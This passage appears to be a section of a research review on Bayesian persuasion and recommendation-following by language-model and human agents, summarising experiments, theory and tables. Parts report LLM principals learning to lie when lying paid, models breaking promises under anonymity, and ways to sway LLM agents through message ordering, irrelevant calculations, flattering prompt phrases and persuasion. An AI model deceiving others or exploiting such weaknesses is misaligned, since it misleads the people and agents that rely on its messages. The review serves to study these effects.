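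Experiments can also change incentives and communication together. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that Grok 3 contributed to a common pot 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time under a manager who could punish it. But the agents with a manager could also talk to each other, and in a separate test talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95%.

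### Acting on known payoffs

Some recent models respond closely to payoffs when they are explicit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave an agent the choice between earning 0.35 for itself and paying a cost $k$ to uncover a hazard in a teammate's task. In the most controlled version, uncovering the hazard guarantees that the team succeeds. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent gets a known share $\alpha$, so it earns more by helping only if $\alpha$ is above $0.35 + k$. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of $k$.

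| Model | Helps when it loses 0.05 by helping | Helps when indifferent | Helps when it gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

On average, each of these models began to help at a share within 0.03 of the predicted one. For comparison, the obedience margin on "work" in the role example is 0.067 when the principal tells the backup to work half the time.

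Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 98% of cases where helping lowered its payoff, although it always correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping its teammate from an unsafe choice. Opus also helped in 46% of all cases where helping lowered its payoff, though it rarely did so just below the threshold.

An agent like this in effect has a different payoff function from the one in its prompt, so a principal that checks the obedience constraints against the assigned payoffs would predict its behaviour wrongly. Fable's behaviour also varied between settings. When Malenfant let the models play the whole game with each other, Fable uncovered the hazard 56% of the time if doing so took nothing off its payoff, and never if it took off 0.40.

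These agents knew the exact outcome of each choice, but an agent that gets a recommendation must also work out what the message implies about the state.

### False recommendations in a live market

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, tested recommendations in GLEE, a competition in which agents and humans bargain, trade and persuade each other. In the persuasion game, only the seller knows whether each unit of a product is good or bad. The seller sends the buyer a message about the unit, and the buyer decides whether to buy it. Each game lasts 20 rounds.

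Galat and Rizoiu entered four sellers that recommended every good unit and a fraction $q$ of the bad ones. For each game, they drew $q$ at random from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing any results from these sellers.

Suppose a unit is good with probability $p$, a good unit is worth $v$ to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $c$. The obedience constraint for "buy" is then

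$$p(v-c) - (1-p)\,q\,c \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \;\le\; s = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{v}{c}-1\right)$$

If a third of units are good and a good one is worth twice its price, $s$ is 1/2, the same limit as in the recommendation letters. If $s$ is at least 1, a rational buyer should keep buying even if the seller recommends everything, because the average unit is worth at least its price.

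An agent that followed every recommendation would buy more from a seller that recommends everything, whatever the payoffs. A rational agent that knew the seller's rule would buy more only when $s$ is at least 1, and would otherwise stop buying. Galat and Rizoiu therefore analysed games with $s$ at least 1 separately from those with $s$ below 1. They assigned 7,391 games and based the main tests on the 6,425 in which the seller sent a fixed text or a yes or no.

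| Games | Effect on sales if buyers follow every recommendation | Effect if buyers are rational and know the rule | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following is rational ($s \ge 1$) | Everything sells | Everything sells | +0.194 (from 0.613 to 0.807) |
| Following is not rational ($s < 1$) | Everything sells | Nothing sells | −0.067 |

Sales are the share of rounds in which the buyer bought. Each effect compares sales when the seller recommends everything with sales when it recommends only good units. The 0.194 rise in sales (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.241) is 52% of what the theory predicts for rational buyers. Sales rose less in a third group of games, where the seller did not know how much the buyer valued the product or that value was hidden in some other way.

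The opposite signs are good evidence that payoffs affected what buyers did. But where following recommendations was irrational, sales fell by only 0.067, while the theory predicts that sales stop completely when buyers know the rule. One reason for the gap is that these sellers made no commitment, so buyers had to learn from experience how often sellers lied.

The purchases within each game fit this explanation. When the seller recommended everything, buyers bought 78% of the time in the first round but 46% by the sixth, the same as with an honest seller. From early to late rounds, the purchase rate fell by 0.123 more than it did with honest sellers, so a one-round test would have missed most of the refusals.

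In an exploratory comparison, persuasive wording did not increase sales. Sales were slightly lower with more rhetorical messages than with the standard text, and about the same with a bare "Yes" or "No", but both differences were within the range of chance.

In a later, unplanned analysis, Galat and Rizoiu found that recommending everything did worse than their earlier selling policy when $s$ was between 1 and 2, and better when it was above 2. If half of the units are good, a buyer who always buys at $s = 2$ earns half the price per unit on average. Buyers in this pool may therefore have needed much more than a bare incentive to keep following recommendations. The finding is tentative, and the earlier policy was not honest either, since it recommended more and more bad units towards the end of a game.

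### What a mixed pool can show

The rates were assigned to games at random, so the average effects describe this pool well. But Galat and Rizoiu could not separate the AI agents from the humans, so we cannot tell from these averages how AI agents respond. The rise in sales could come mostly from one group, and a 52% response could mean that every buyer responded about halfway or that about half responded fully.

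Even the AI agents in the pool may not have used a language model to decide each move. Galat and Rizoiu's own agents followed fixed rules during play, without consulting a model, and other entrants' agents may have done the same. Behavior in the pool also changed quickly. In the bargaining game, the same opponents' acceptance rate for near-equal offers fell from 45% to 33% within 18 hours. The confidence intervals treat each game as independent, but some opponents played many games, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

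### How well language models update on messages

An agent needs a roughly correct belief about the state to follow a recommendation for the right reason. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely six models follow Bayes' rule. They used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the court, and the prosecution revealed evidence over three rounds.

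The stronger models clearly distinguished strong evidence from weak. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the evidence that most favoured conviction came first, and in 22% when the order was reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, convicted in 47% and 31%. In cases where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, Cheng and colleagues could also compute the correct posterior. The large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with it, and the small models' beliefs correlated less.

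Bayes' rule also implies that the order of the evidence makes no difference once the court has seen all of it. All six models violated this, even when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule. They tended to discount weak evidence if strong evidence had come first. A principal could exploit this by choosing the order of its messages, a possibility the standard model does not account for.

Instructions had a large effect on how agents updated their beliefs. Prompting GPT-5 to mix its Bayesian belief with a fixed reference belief lowered the conviction rate after the strongest evidence from 87% to 26%. So even a model that can apply Bayes' rule may not do so if its prompt, or a persona in it, calls for another way of reasoning.

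Training can reduce the errors. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three small models for stating beliefs close to those that a given updating rule implies, including rules that imitate human biases. On new parameter values, the average error fell from 0.24 to 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.27 to 0.17 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.28 to 0.23 for Mistral-7B. In the role example with $q = 1/2$, the correct belief after "work" is only 0.067 above the threshold for working. An agent with errors this large could easily form a belief below the threshold, although a simple numerical rule should be easier to apply than one based on trial testimony.

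### Some models are easy to persuade

A message's effect on a language model can depend more on which model receives it than on which model writes it. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model try to persuade another to support a debatable claim. The receiving model stated its position on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", before and after one or three rounds of argument. The table shows the average rise in support.

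| Receiving model | DeepSeek-R1, one round | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds | Untrained Llama-3.2-3B, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.21 |

In one round, replacing the small persuader with the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 added between 0.10 and 0.27 points. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Mistral-7B as the receiver added more than 1.2 points with either persuader.

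Mistral's average answer rose by 1.48 points, which is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Suppose the seven answers are evenly spaced and a rational agent always gives the one closest to its belief. Its beliefs must average back to its prior, so no disclosure rule can raise its average answer by a full point. The larger rise suggests that Mistral moved towards whatever position the message supported, unless its initial beliefs were badly calibrated.

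Cheng and You did find some agreement with the theory. Persuasion generally achieved more when the receiving model's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high than when it was low. In a separate check, 45 people read 149 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, and their ratings indicated that its opinions changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. Llama also changed its opinions least in a single round, so this check provides little evidence about Mistral. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not fully rational receivers.

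They also trained Llama-3.2-3B as a persuader by reinforcement learning, with Llama-3.1-8B as the only receiver. Training raised its one-round gain against Mistral from 1.21 to 1.45, so what it learned carried over to a model it had not trained with. All three receiving models are small and much weaker than those in Malenfant's test. The task also had no explicit payoffs, so it measures how easily a model changes its stated opinion, not whether it follows a recommendation when doing so raises its payoff.

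### Stating the disclosure rule in conversation

In Bayesian persuasion, the agent has to know the disclosure rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the principal explains the rule in the same message as the recommendation. For example, a car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the seller is lying. The agent can infer that the seller praises every good car and 80% of the bad ones. One version of the message then works through the calculation with Bayes' rule, and another makes the same case in everyday language.

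In 1,000 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.1, agents that knew about Bayesian persuasion accepted 98% of proposals when the message included the calculation. They accepted 21% when the principal used a simple appeal and 38% when it used stronger rhetoric.

To see whether payoffs mattered, He and colleagues multiplied the agent's loss from accepting in the bad state by different factors:

| Message | Loss × 0.1 | Loss × 0.5 | Loss × 1 | Loss × 1.5 | Loss × 3 |
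|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with calculation | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 31% |
| Rule in everyday language | 100% | 88% | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Simple appeal | 98% | 80% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Stronger rhetoric | 99% | 78% | 8% | 7% | 7% |

Acceptance fell as the loss grew, so these agents were not simply doing whatever the message asked. But the principal also knew the payoffs and may have changed its messages in response, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss on the agents' decisions. The evidence is also weaker in the everyday version than in the others, because agents accepted half the time even when the loss was three times as large. He and colleagues attribute this to the strong effect of narrative on the agents' beliefs, but it could equally mean that agents paid less attention to the size of the loss without explicit numbers.

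A further test suggests that the appearance of a calculation mattered more than its content. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both principal and agent, He and colleagues compared correct calculations with two altered versions. One kept the format but gave wrong results. The other kept the chain of calculation, but its numbers referred to something irrelevant to the decision.

| Calculation in the message | Agent that knows about Bayesian persuasion | Agent that does not |
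|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 47% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |

The agents noticed many of the errors, but an irrelevant calculation persuaded them nearly as often as a correct one. Small models such as Qwen3-0.6B accepted most readily, apparently without checking the argument. Adding a phrase like "You are a very rational person" to the prompt raised acceptance from 89% to 97% among agents that knew about Bayesian persuasion. The phrase did not affect the payoffs, so changing the prompt alone can change compliance.

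A deeper problem with treating high acceptance as rational obedience is that the principal describes its rule after seeing the state, and nothing makes it follow that rule, so the description is cheap talk. An agent that accepts 98% of the time may have calculated perfectly but trusted a rule that the principal never used.

The same concern arises whenever language models give advice without a binding rule. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) therefore compares their honesty with the predictions of cheap-talk theory, in which communication becomes less informative as the adviser's interests diverge from the user's.

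### Adapting by changing the prompt

A language model agent can also adapt to a game without any change to its weights. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* treats each side's prompt as its strategy. For the professor, for instance, the prompt might set the tone of a letter. The method repeats two steps:

1. It estimates how every pair of prompts performs and finds an equilibrium, a mix of prompts for each side.
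2. It asks a language model to propose a new prompt for each side that would do better against the other side's current mix.

The search stops when neither side finds an improvement. The agent's prompt represents commitment by including the parts of the principal's prompt that shape the principal's messages. The search also penalizes the principal for violating a sampled version of the extended obedience constraints.

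The paper tested this on recommendation letters, the courtroom example and a police force that tells drivers where it patrols, with 20 runs of each. The principals learned to report truthfully when the facts favoured them and to misreport some of the other cases, much as the theory predicts. After ten rounds of search, the amount either side could gain from a better response had fallen to about 0.1. Even fully honest letters are worth only 1/3 to the employer, so with a remaining gain of 0.1, agents could still disobey recommendations fairly often.

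In one direct test of the agent, the researchers fixed the principal's messages to reveal either everything or nothing and let only the agent's prompt adapt. The agent learned the best response in all three problems. This is better evidence of obedience than a high rate of compliance, because an employer that hired after any letter would have lost money when the letters were uninformative. The result does not show that a model would respond this way with an ordinary prompt, because the search selected instructions that produced this response.

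Removing the obedience penalty changed how often the principal lied, but removing the commitment step made little difference. The paper suggests that reputation may have replaced commitment.

The underlying model's training also affected the principal. With an ordinary aligned model, the principal always learned to describe strong students as strong, though its honesty rose and fell as it learned. With a version of Llama that lacked this alignment, the principal's honesty was steadier but did not always reach the optimal level.

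In a longer version of the game, the same agent met the principal five times and could see the history. The principal began fairly honestly, then found that lying earned it a higher reward. When the principal lied too much, the agent began to ignore its messages, and the principal eventually settled on a low rate of lying. Lin and colleagues had suggested that an employer might ignore letters to get more honest ones, but had not tested it. The agents here could do this because their prompts could depend on what had happened so far.

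### Agents that can bargain over the rule

An agent that can refuse messages has some bargaining power. *Information Bargaining* argues that the principal in the standard model has an advantage because it knows the state and because it proposes the disclosure rule first, so the agent can only accept or reject the rule. The principal loses the second advantage if the agent can commit to a response before the principal commits to a rule.

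The researchers tested this with language models told to be rational and self-interested. They first gave five models 62 versions of bargaining and persuasion problems with known solutions. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave answers that correlated strongly with the theory (0.89 and 0.85). The three chat models' answers correlated less strongly (0.28 to 0.49), so the researchers excluded those models from the main test.

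In the repeated persuasion game, the payoffs match those in the recommendation letters, so the proposer can get at most 2/3 and an equal split gives each side 1/3. In twelve runs with o3, the proposer averaged 0.66 when the same side always proposed and 0.49 when the two sides took turns. The two sides reached an agreement every time.

With a fixed proposer, the other side accepted a rule that gave it almost no reason to follow the messages. In theory, a perfectly rational agent would do the same, whereas the buyers in GLEE seemed to need a much stronger reason. But the models were prompted to solve the game as rational players, and both had already passed a test of whether they give the theoretical answer. The result therefore shows that they can work out what a rational agent would accept, but not whether they would accept it in ordinary use.

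### Agents that can check the message

An agent that can check some of what it hears depends less on the principal's commitment. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which a sender describes a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car to a receiver. The sender may leave things out or exaggerate, but is penalized if a reliable check exposes a lie. The receiver can pay to check some of the statements before estimating the truth, and both sides know the payoffs and the cost of checking.

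Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments among five language models. The models that were best at persuading were often poor at resisting persuasion, and how well a model did depended heavily on its opponent. So a designer cannot assume that a model that is skilled as a principal will also judge recommendations well.

A language model distilled the most successful games in the tournament into a short playbook, which Mahmud and colleagues added to the receivers' prompts. The receivers then made better estimates relative to what they spent on checks, in all three settings and against different senders. Here, too, new instructions made the agents better at judging messages without further training.

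## What happens when someone controls what a whole group is told?

Experimenters have tried to steer groups by recommending an action to each agent, choosing which facts each agent sees, or offering to make the agents' decisions for them. Only recommendations can be obeyed or disobeyed, since choosing an agent's facts gives it no advice to reject, and an agent that hands over its decision can no longer reject anything. Experiments without recommendations can show that information changes a group's results, but they can't test whether an obedience constraint predicts what each agent does.

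### Public and private recommendations in the laboratory

The closest test of obedience constraints with several agents used human participants. In *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023), 432 people played a version of Bergemann and Morris's investment game, in which two workers each decide whether to work on a project. Working earns money in a good state and loses money in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. A computer played the manager and recommended an action to each worker. Participants saw the manager's disclosure rule before playing, and after each round they learned what the other action would have earned them.

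In one version of the game, working is more attractive if the partner also works, and in the other it is less attractive. Resting always earned 170 points. The manager always recommends work in the good state. In the bad state, the manager sometimes recommends work to both workers under a public rule, but under a private rule recommends it to at most one and hides each worker's message from the other. Each participant played 20 rounds at each of three obedience margins.

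| Expected gain from obeying "work" | Chance that a worker hears "work" in the bad state (private rule) | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 points | 14% | 90% |
| about 4.5 points | 34% | 78% |
| a loss of about 5.5 points | 48% | 66% |

Obedience fell as the margin shrank, but it was below 100% even at the largest margin and did not drop sharply when the margin turned negative. These rates include recommendations to rest, which are easy to follow. When working together paid more and the obedience constraints held, participants worked in 44% of cases, compared with 64% if everyone had obeyed, so they followed at most 69% of the recommendations to work.

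Some of this obedience may have had little to do with payoffs. Ziegler also offered participants lotteries with the same expected payoffs as obeying a recommendation to work when the partner also obeys. About 86% took the lottery that matched the largest margin, 45% took the one that matched the small margin, and 12% took the one with an expected loss. Yet in the game, participants obeyed more than half of the recommendations to work that carried an expected loss. The comparison isn't exact, because in one version of the game working pays more when the partner disobeys. Ziegler also found that most choices were close to the best response to participants' stated beliefs.

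Participants moved further from full obedience with experience, following recommendations about 0.3 percentage points less often each round. But when working together paid more, groups rarely settled on the worse equilibrium, in which everyone rests. At the small margin, only 4% of groups came close to it.

### Why private messages did no better

In theory, the manager should use public messages when working together pays more, and private ones when it pays less. When it paid more, public messages raised the share of participants who worked by 9 percentage points over private ones, though theory predicted only 3. When it paid less, private messages should have raised the share by about 4 points, but the two kinds did equally well because participants followed private recommendations about 5 points less often.

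Ziegler offers two explanations, both from analyses that were not planned in advance. One is that private rules are harder to reason about. Participants made more mistakes in quizzes about them, and their behaviour varied more within groups, which made partners less predictable. This explanation fits the results better in the version where working pays more if the partner also works. In the other version, a partner who ignores "work" makes working more profitable, so unreliable partners should not discourage it.

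The other explanation concerns bad advice. Participants who were advised to work in the bad state in the first round of a private rule worked 12 percentage points less often from then on. The same experience under a public rule had almost no effect, although the losses were similar. Ziegler concludes that people dislike being the only one misled. A trained AI agent may not have this dislike, but private rules could still be harder for it to learn.

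In a second experiment with 360 participants, people played the manager and chose among the six rules. They used public messages in 55% of rounds, and that share was 22 percentage points higher when working together paid more. They often chose rules that broke the obedience constraint, and would have got more work out of their workers by asking for less.

### Recommendations that only coordinate

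Ziegler's messages revealed a hidden fact and also coordinated the two workers. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested messages that only coordinated the players. Their 192 subjects played Chicken, a game in which two players each get 7 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3, so each player wants to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

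Subjects received private recommendations for 20 rounds, with changing partners. The experimenters announced how they drew the recommendations, using one of four rules:

- The good rule recommends that one player defects, that the other does, or that both cooperate, each a third of the time.
- The coin-toss rule picks one player to defect and tells the other to cooperate.
- The bad rule tells both to defect 20% of the time and otherwise tells one to defect and one to cooperate. It satisfies the obedience constraints, but following it earns each player only 4.8 on average, less than the 5.4 they would get in the symmetric equilibrium without recommendations.
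- The generous rule tells both to cooperate 80% of the time. It would earn each player 6.8, but it breaks the obedience constraint because a player told to cooperate gains by defecting.

The third column of the table gives the usual obedience margin, which assumes that the partner obeys. The fourth gives the margin based on how often partners in the experiment obeyed.

| Rule | Recommendation | Margin if the partner obeys | Margin given partners' actual play | Followed |
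|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | defect | 2 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Good | cooperate | 0.5 | 0.51 | 73% |
| Coin toss | defect | 2 | 0.89 | 57% |
| Coin toss | cooperate | 3 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Bad | defect | 0.33 | −0.02 | 48% |
| Bad | cooperate | 3 | 0.39 | 63% |
| Generous | defect | 2 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Generous | cooperate | −1.44 | 0.03 | 61% |

Players who ignored the messages and played the symmetric equilibrium would still have matched 40% of the recommendations to defect and 60% of those to cooperate. Compared with these rates, subjects clearly responded to the good and coin-toss rules but hardly at all to the other two. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow recommendations if the obedience constraints hold and following pays better than the equilibria available without recommendations. The statistical evidence is modest because there were only four sessions per rule.

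The results for the bad rule show how much doubt about a partner's obedience can matter. A player told to cooperate should have a margin of 3 if the partner defects as told, but partners obeyed that message less than half the time, which reduced the margin to 0.39. An earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma, which Duffy and Feltovich describe, also suggests that this doubt matters. Its subjects followed about 80% of private recommendations in a similar game, and usually more when they played against a program that always obeyed.

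Nearly all experiments of this kind have two players with two actions each, according to *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022). That study tests a larger group by giving private route recommendations to a few human drivers among many simulated ones.

### Choosing what language models see of each other

Experiments with groups of language models have mostly changed what the agents know, without recommending anything. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) trained a manager by reinforcement learning to control how much agents saw of each other's past behaviour. Twenty copies of Llama 3 70B, linked in a random network, played a prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours for 20 steps. After the first step, an agent playing a neighbour always saw the last moves in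 their game. The manager could also show the agent the long-run cooperation rates of itself and that neighbour, or of itself and its whole neighbourhood. The manager's reward was the agents' total payoff.

| What agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the manager chose for each agent | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's record | 76% | 88% |
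| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and that neighbour's record | 11% | 4% |

These figures are averages over ten runs. Tests of single decisions suggest that the manager can raise cooperation by showing good records and hiding poor ones. After both players had defected, Llama cooperated 49% of the time when it saw only the last moves, at least 68% of the time when it also learned that its neighbourhood often cooperated, and never when it learned that its neighbourhood rarely cooperated.

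A rational agent that knew of such a rule would treat a missing record as bad news. Chen and colleagues did not describe the manager's rule in the agents' prompts, so the effect might shrink if agents knew about it. They also adjusted the prompts until the agents responded sensibly to information. One added sentence asking the model to act as if it were taking part raised its rate of cooperation on the first move from zero to about half.

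More information can make a group do worse, and how much it helps or hurts depends on the model. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in trade, bargaining and auctions, with each agent told to maximize its own gain. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew how the buyers and sellers ranked but not their exact values and costs, compared with 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. With the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so fewer trades went through.

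In a simple trading game with two resources, exact figures lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources, good trades were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with exact figures. Two rational models with the same payoffs and information should not respond in opposite ways, so a principal would have to test the models it uses.

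Splitting information among agents can make them less successful even when they share a goal. In *TeamGym* (2026), Park, Jeong and colleagues divided the facts needed for legal, financial, medical and software decisions among team members. Across eight models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single model with all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in longer documents. A principal that hides information to improve incentives would have to weigh the benefit against losses like these.

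### Messages between the agents

Agents that can talk to each other also influence what the group knows. In the common-pot game of Seyedin and colleagues, groups without a manager cooperated 59% of the time when they could not communicate, 92% when they could send public messages, and 70% when they could send only private ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with only private messages (31.5%) than with no communication (55.5%). Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation in these figures. As in Ziegler's experiment, private messages worked less well than public ones, but here the messages contained the agents' own deals and promises rather than recommendations from a principal.

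The managers in this game see each contribution, while the workers see only the total. But the managers influence the workers mainly through punishments and rewards, which change payoffs. The experimenters did vary one piece of information directly, by making punishment anonymous. Most models then broke their promises more often, although GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0% to 2.4%.

An AI assistant could also decide which messages to pass between team members. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses this in theory, without an experiment. Two workers each know their local conditions and how strongly they would like to respond. The assistant announces a project forecast, passes each worker's report to the other, and lets both choose their own actions.

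The forecast affects whether the workers report honestly. Suppose each worker cares equally about reaching its own target and matching its coworker. In the model, the coworker then moves on average only a third of the way towards the target a worker reports. If a moderate worker's target is 4 and a more ambitious worker's would be 6, an honest report moves the coworker to 1.33 and an exaggerated one to 2. Since 2 is closer to 4, the moderate worker exaggerates. With a lower forecast, the two targets might be 0.2 and 2.2. Exaggerating would then move the coworker to 0.73, well past 0.2, so the moderate worker does better by reporting honestly.

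The firm can therefore gain from a vaguer forecast that groups some high states with lower ones, because workers then keep reporting their preferences honestly. But if coordination matters enough, the firm does better by revealing the full forecast and doing without those reports, because the reports would lead workers to accommodate each other's private aims. The firm's best policy can also leave workers worse off than if they had talked without the assistant.

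Sinchaisri and Wang also consider two separate programs, each choosing what to pass on from one worker's report. In the equilibrium the firm prefers, this never does worse than forwarding everything, and sometimes does better. In their numerical examples, fully disclosing the forecast captures most of the gains when workers agree with the firm on the direction of the response. These results concern honest reporting. The assistant never tells a worker what to do, so the model does not address whether workers follow recommendations.

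### Handing the decision to a mediator

A group can also let a mediator act for it, as the reinforcement learning agents of Ivanov and colleagues did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *CoopEval*. They also proved that a mediator can make an outcome an equilibrium if it is better for every agent than some equilibrium of the original game. But it remains an equilibrium for every agent to defect instead of delegating, so the theorem does not predict what agents will do.

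In the experiment, each agent proposed a mediator, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The mediator's full plan was public. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public good game. The average payoff was 0.07 without a mediator and 0.70 with one, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

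Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 0.86 with a mediator, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.76, Qwen3-30B 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. Some proposed mediators were flawed because delegating to them was not an equilibrium. It was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators in the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and under a smaller share in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the models with the highest payoffs, the average rose to 1.

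These mediators knew nothing that the agents did not. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that knew the agents' exact values and proposed trades that took effect only if both agents accepted. It achieved nearly all the possible gains, whereas agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better without the exact values. Because either agent could refuse, this is closer to a recommendation than delegation is. But the mediator proposed a complete trade to both agents, so neither had to act on a private message without knowing what the other would do.

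### Roles and obedience in one experiment

No experiment appears to have varied what agents know about their own roles while measuring whether each agent followed its recommendation. The two laboratory studies measured obedience, but in Ziegler's the hidden fact was the same for both workers, and the Chicken experiment had no hidden fact. The auctions come closest, because some agents learned where they ranked among the buyers or sellers, but nobody recommended a price to them.

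| Experiment | Who controlled the information | What an agent could not see | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | A computer, then human managers | The state and, under private rules, the partner's message | Each person's obedience |
| Duffy and Feltovich | The experimenters | The partner's recommendation | Each person's obedience |
| Chen and colleagues | A trained manager | Parts of other agents' records | Cooperation and total payoff |
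| Erdogan and colleagues | The experimenters | Others' exact values and costs, in some conditions | Offers and gains |
| Park and colleagues | The experimenters | Teammates' facts | The team's decision |
| Seyedin and colleagues | The experimenters, through the rules of the game | Other workers' contributions and private messages | Contributions and broken promises |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Nobody, since the mediator's plan was public | Whether the others would delegate | Delegation and payoffs |

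Ziegler found that public messages do as well as private ones, but this may not hold for messages about roles. In that experiment, "work" was good news for both workers, so a public message could persuade them both. With a critical agent and a backup, no public message can get both to work. Private recommendations can get an average of 5/3 agents to work, compared with 1 under full disclosure, so they would still do better as long as agents obeyed a private "work" recommendation more than 60% as often as they obey "work" under full disclosure. Ziegler's participants followed private recommendations only about 5 percentage points less often than public ones, but nobody has measured the difference for AI agents that are unsure of their roles.

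## How much margin should a recommendation leave, and how can obedience be tested?

Before sending private recommendations, a principal has to decide how much incentive to give each agent to obey. Under the optimal rule, an agent told to work is exactly indifferent between working and not working, so a small error by either side can stop the agent from working. The principal can guard against this by asking for less work.

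### Why the optimal rule is fragile

*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) retells the recommendation letters example with apples. The seller praises 49.9% of the bad apples, just few enough for a rational buyer to buy every praised one. But the buyer stops buying altogether if it thinks 32% of apples are good instead of 33.3%, if it values a good apple at 0.98 instead of 1, or if the seller's random device praises 50.1% of the bad apples.

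The critical agent and the backup are just as sensitive at $q = 2/3$. If the cost of working is really 0.61 instead of 0.6, both agents always rest, and the average number of workers falls from 5/3 to 0. Full disclosure would still get one agent to work.

Wording can cause the same failure. In Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), *Information Design with Large Language Models*, the way the principal describes a situation shifts the agent's prior. In their example, a prosecutor recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps the two groups, but its numbers fit this version.) A judge who initially believes that 33% of defendants are guilty never convicts, while one who believes that a third are guilty convicts about two thirds of all defendants. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the recommendation rule has a message that it might send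 in every state, then for almost all payoffs, the principal's payoff jumps like this at some prior.

They also prove that the principal's best payoff changes only gradually with the agent's prior if the principal can adjust its rule. A small change to the rule therefore restores obedience and reduces the principal's payoff in proportion to the error.

This requires every action to be strictly best under some belief. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails. A recruiter who is certain that a candidate is qualified is indifferent between a short contract and a long one, and under any other belief the long contract is worse. The candidate can expect a payoff of 0.5 if the recruiter breaks the tie in the candidate's favour. If the recruiter likes the long contract even slightly less, no message can persuade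 the recruiter to offer it, and the candidate gets less than 0.1. The paper also shows that such cases are exceptional. In the role example, an agent that knows it is critical gains 0.4 by working, so the principal can always create some margin.

### What a margin costs

To leave a margin of $\Delta$ on "work", the principal must make an agent that hears it at least $0.6 + \Delta$ sure of being critical. Since exactly one agent is critical, the average number of workers is then at most

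$$\frac{1}{0.6 + \Delta}$$

Lowering $q$ from 2/3 to 1/2 cuts the average from 5/3 to 3/2 and gives a margin of 1/15.

| $q$ | Average workers | Margin on "work" | Highest cost at which agents obey | Lowest prior chance of being critical at which they obey | Agents' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
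| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | any | 0.4 |

The fourth and fifth columns each change one number and keep the others as the principal assumed.

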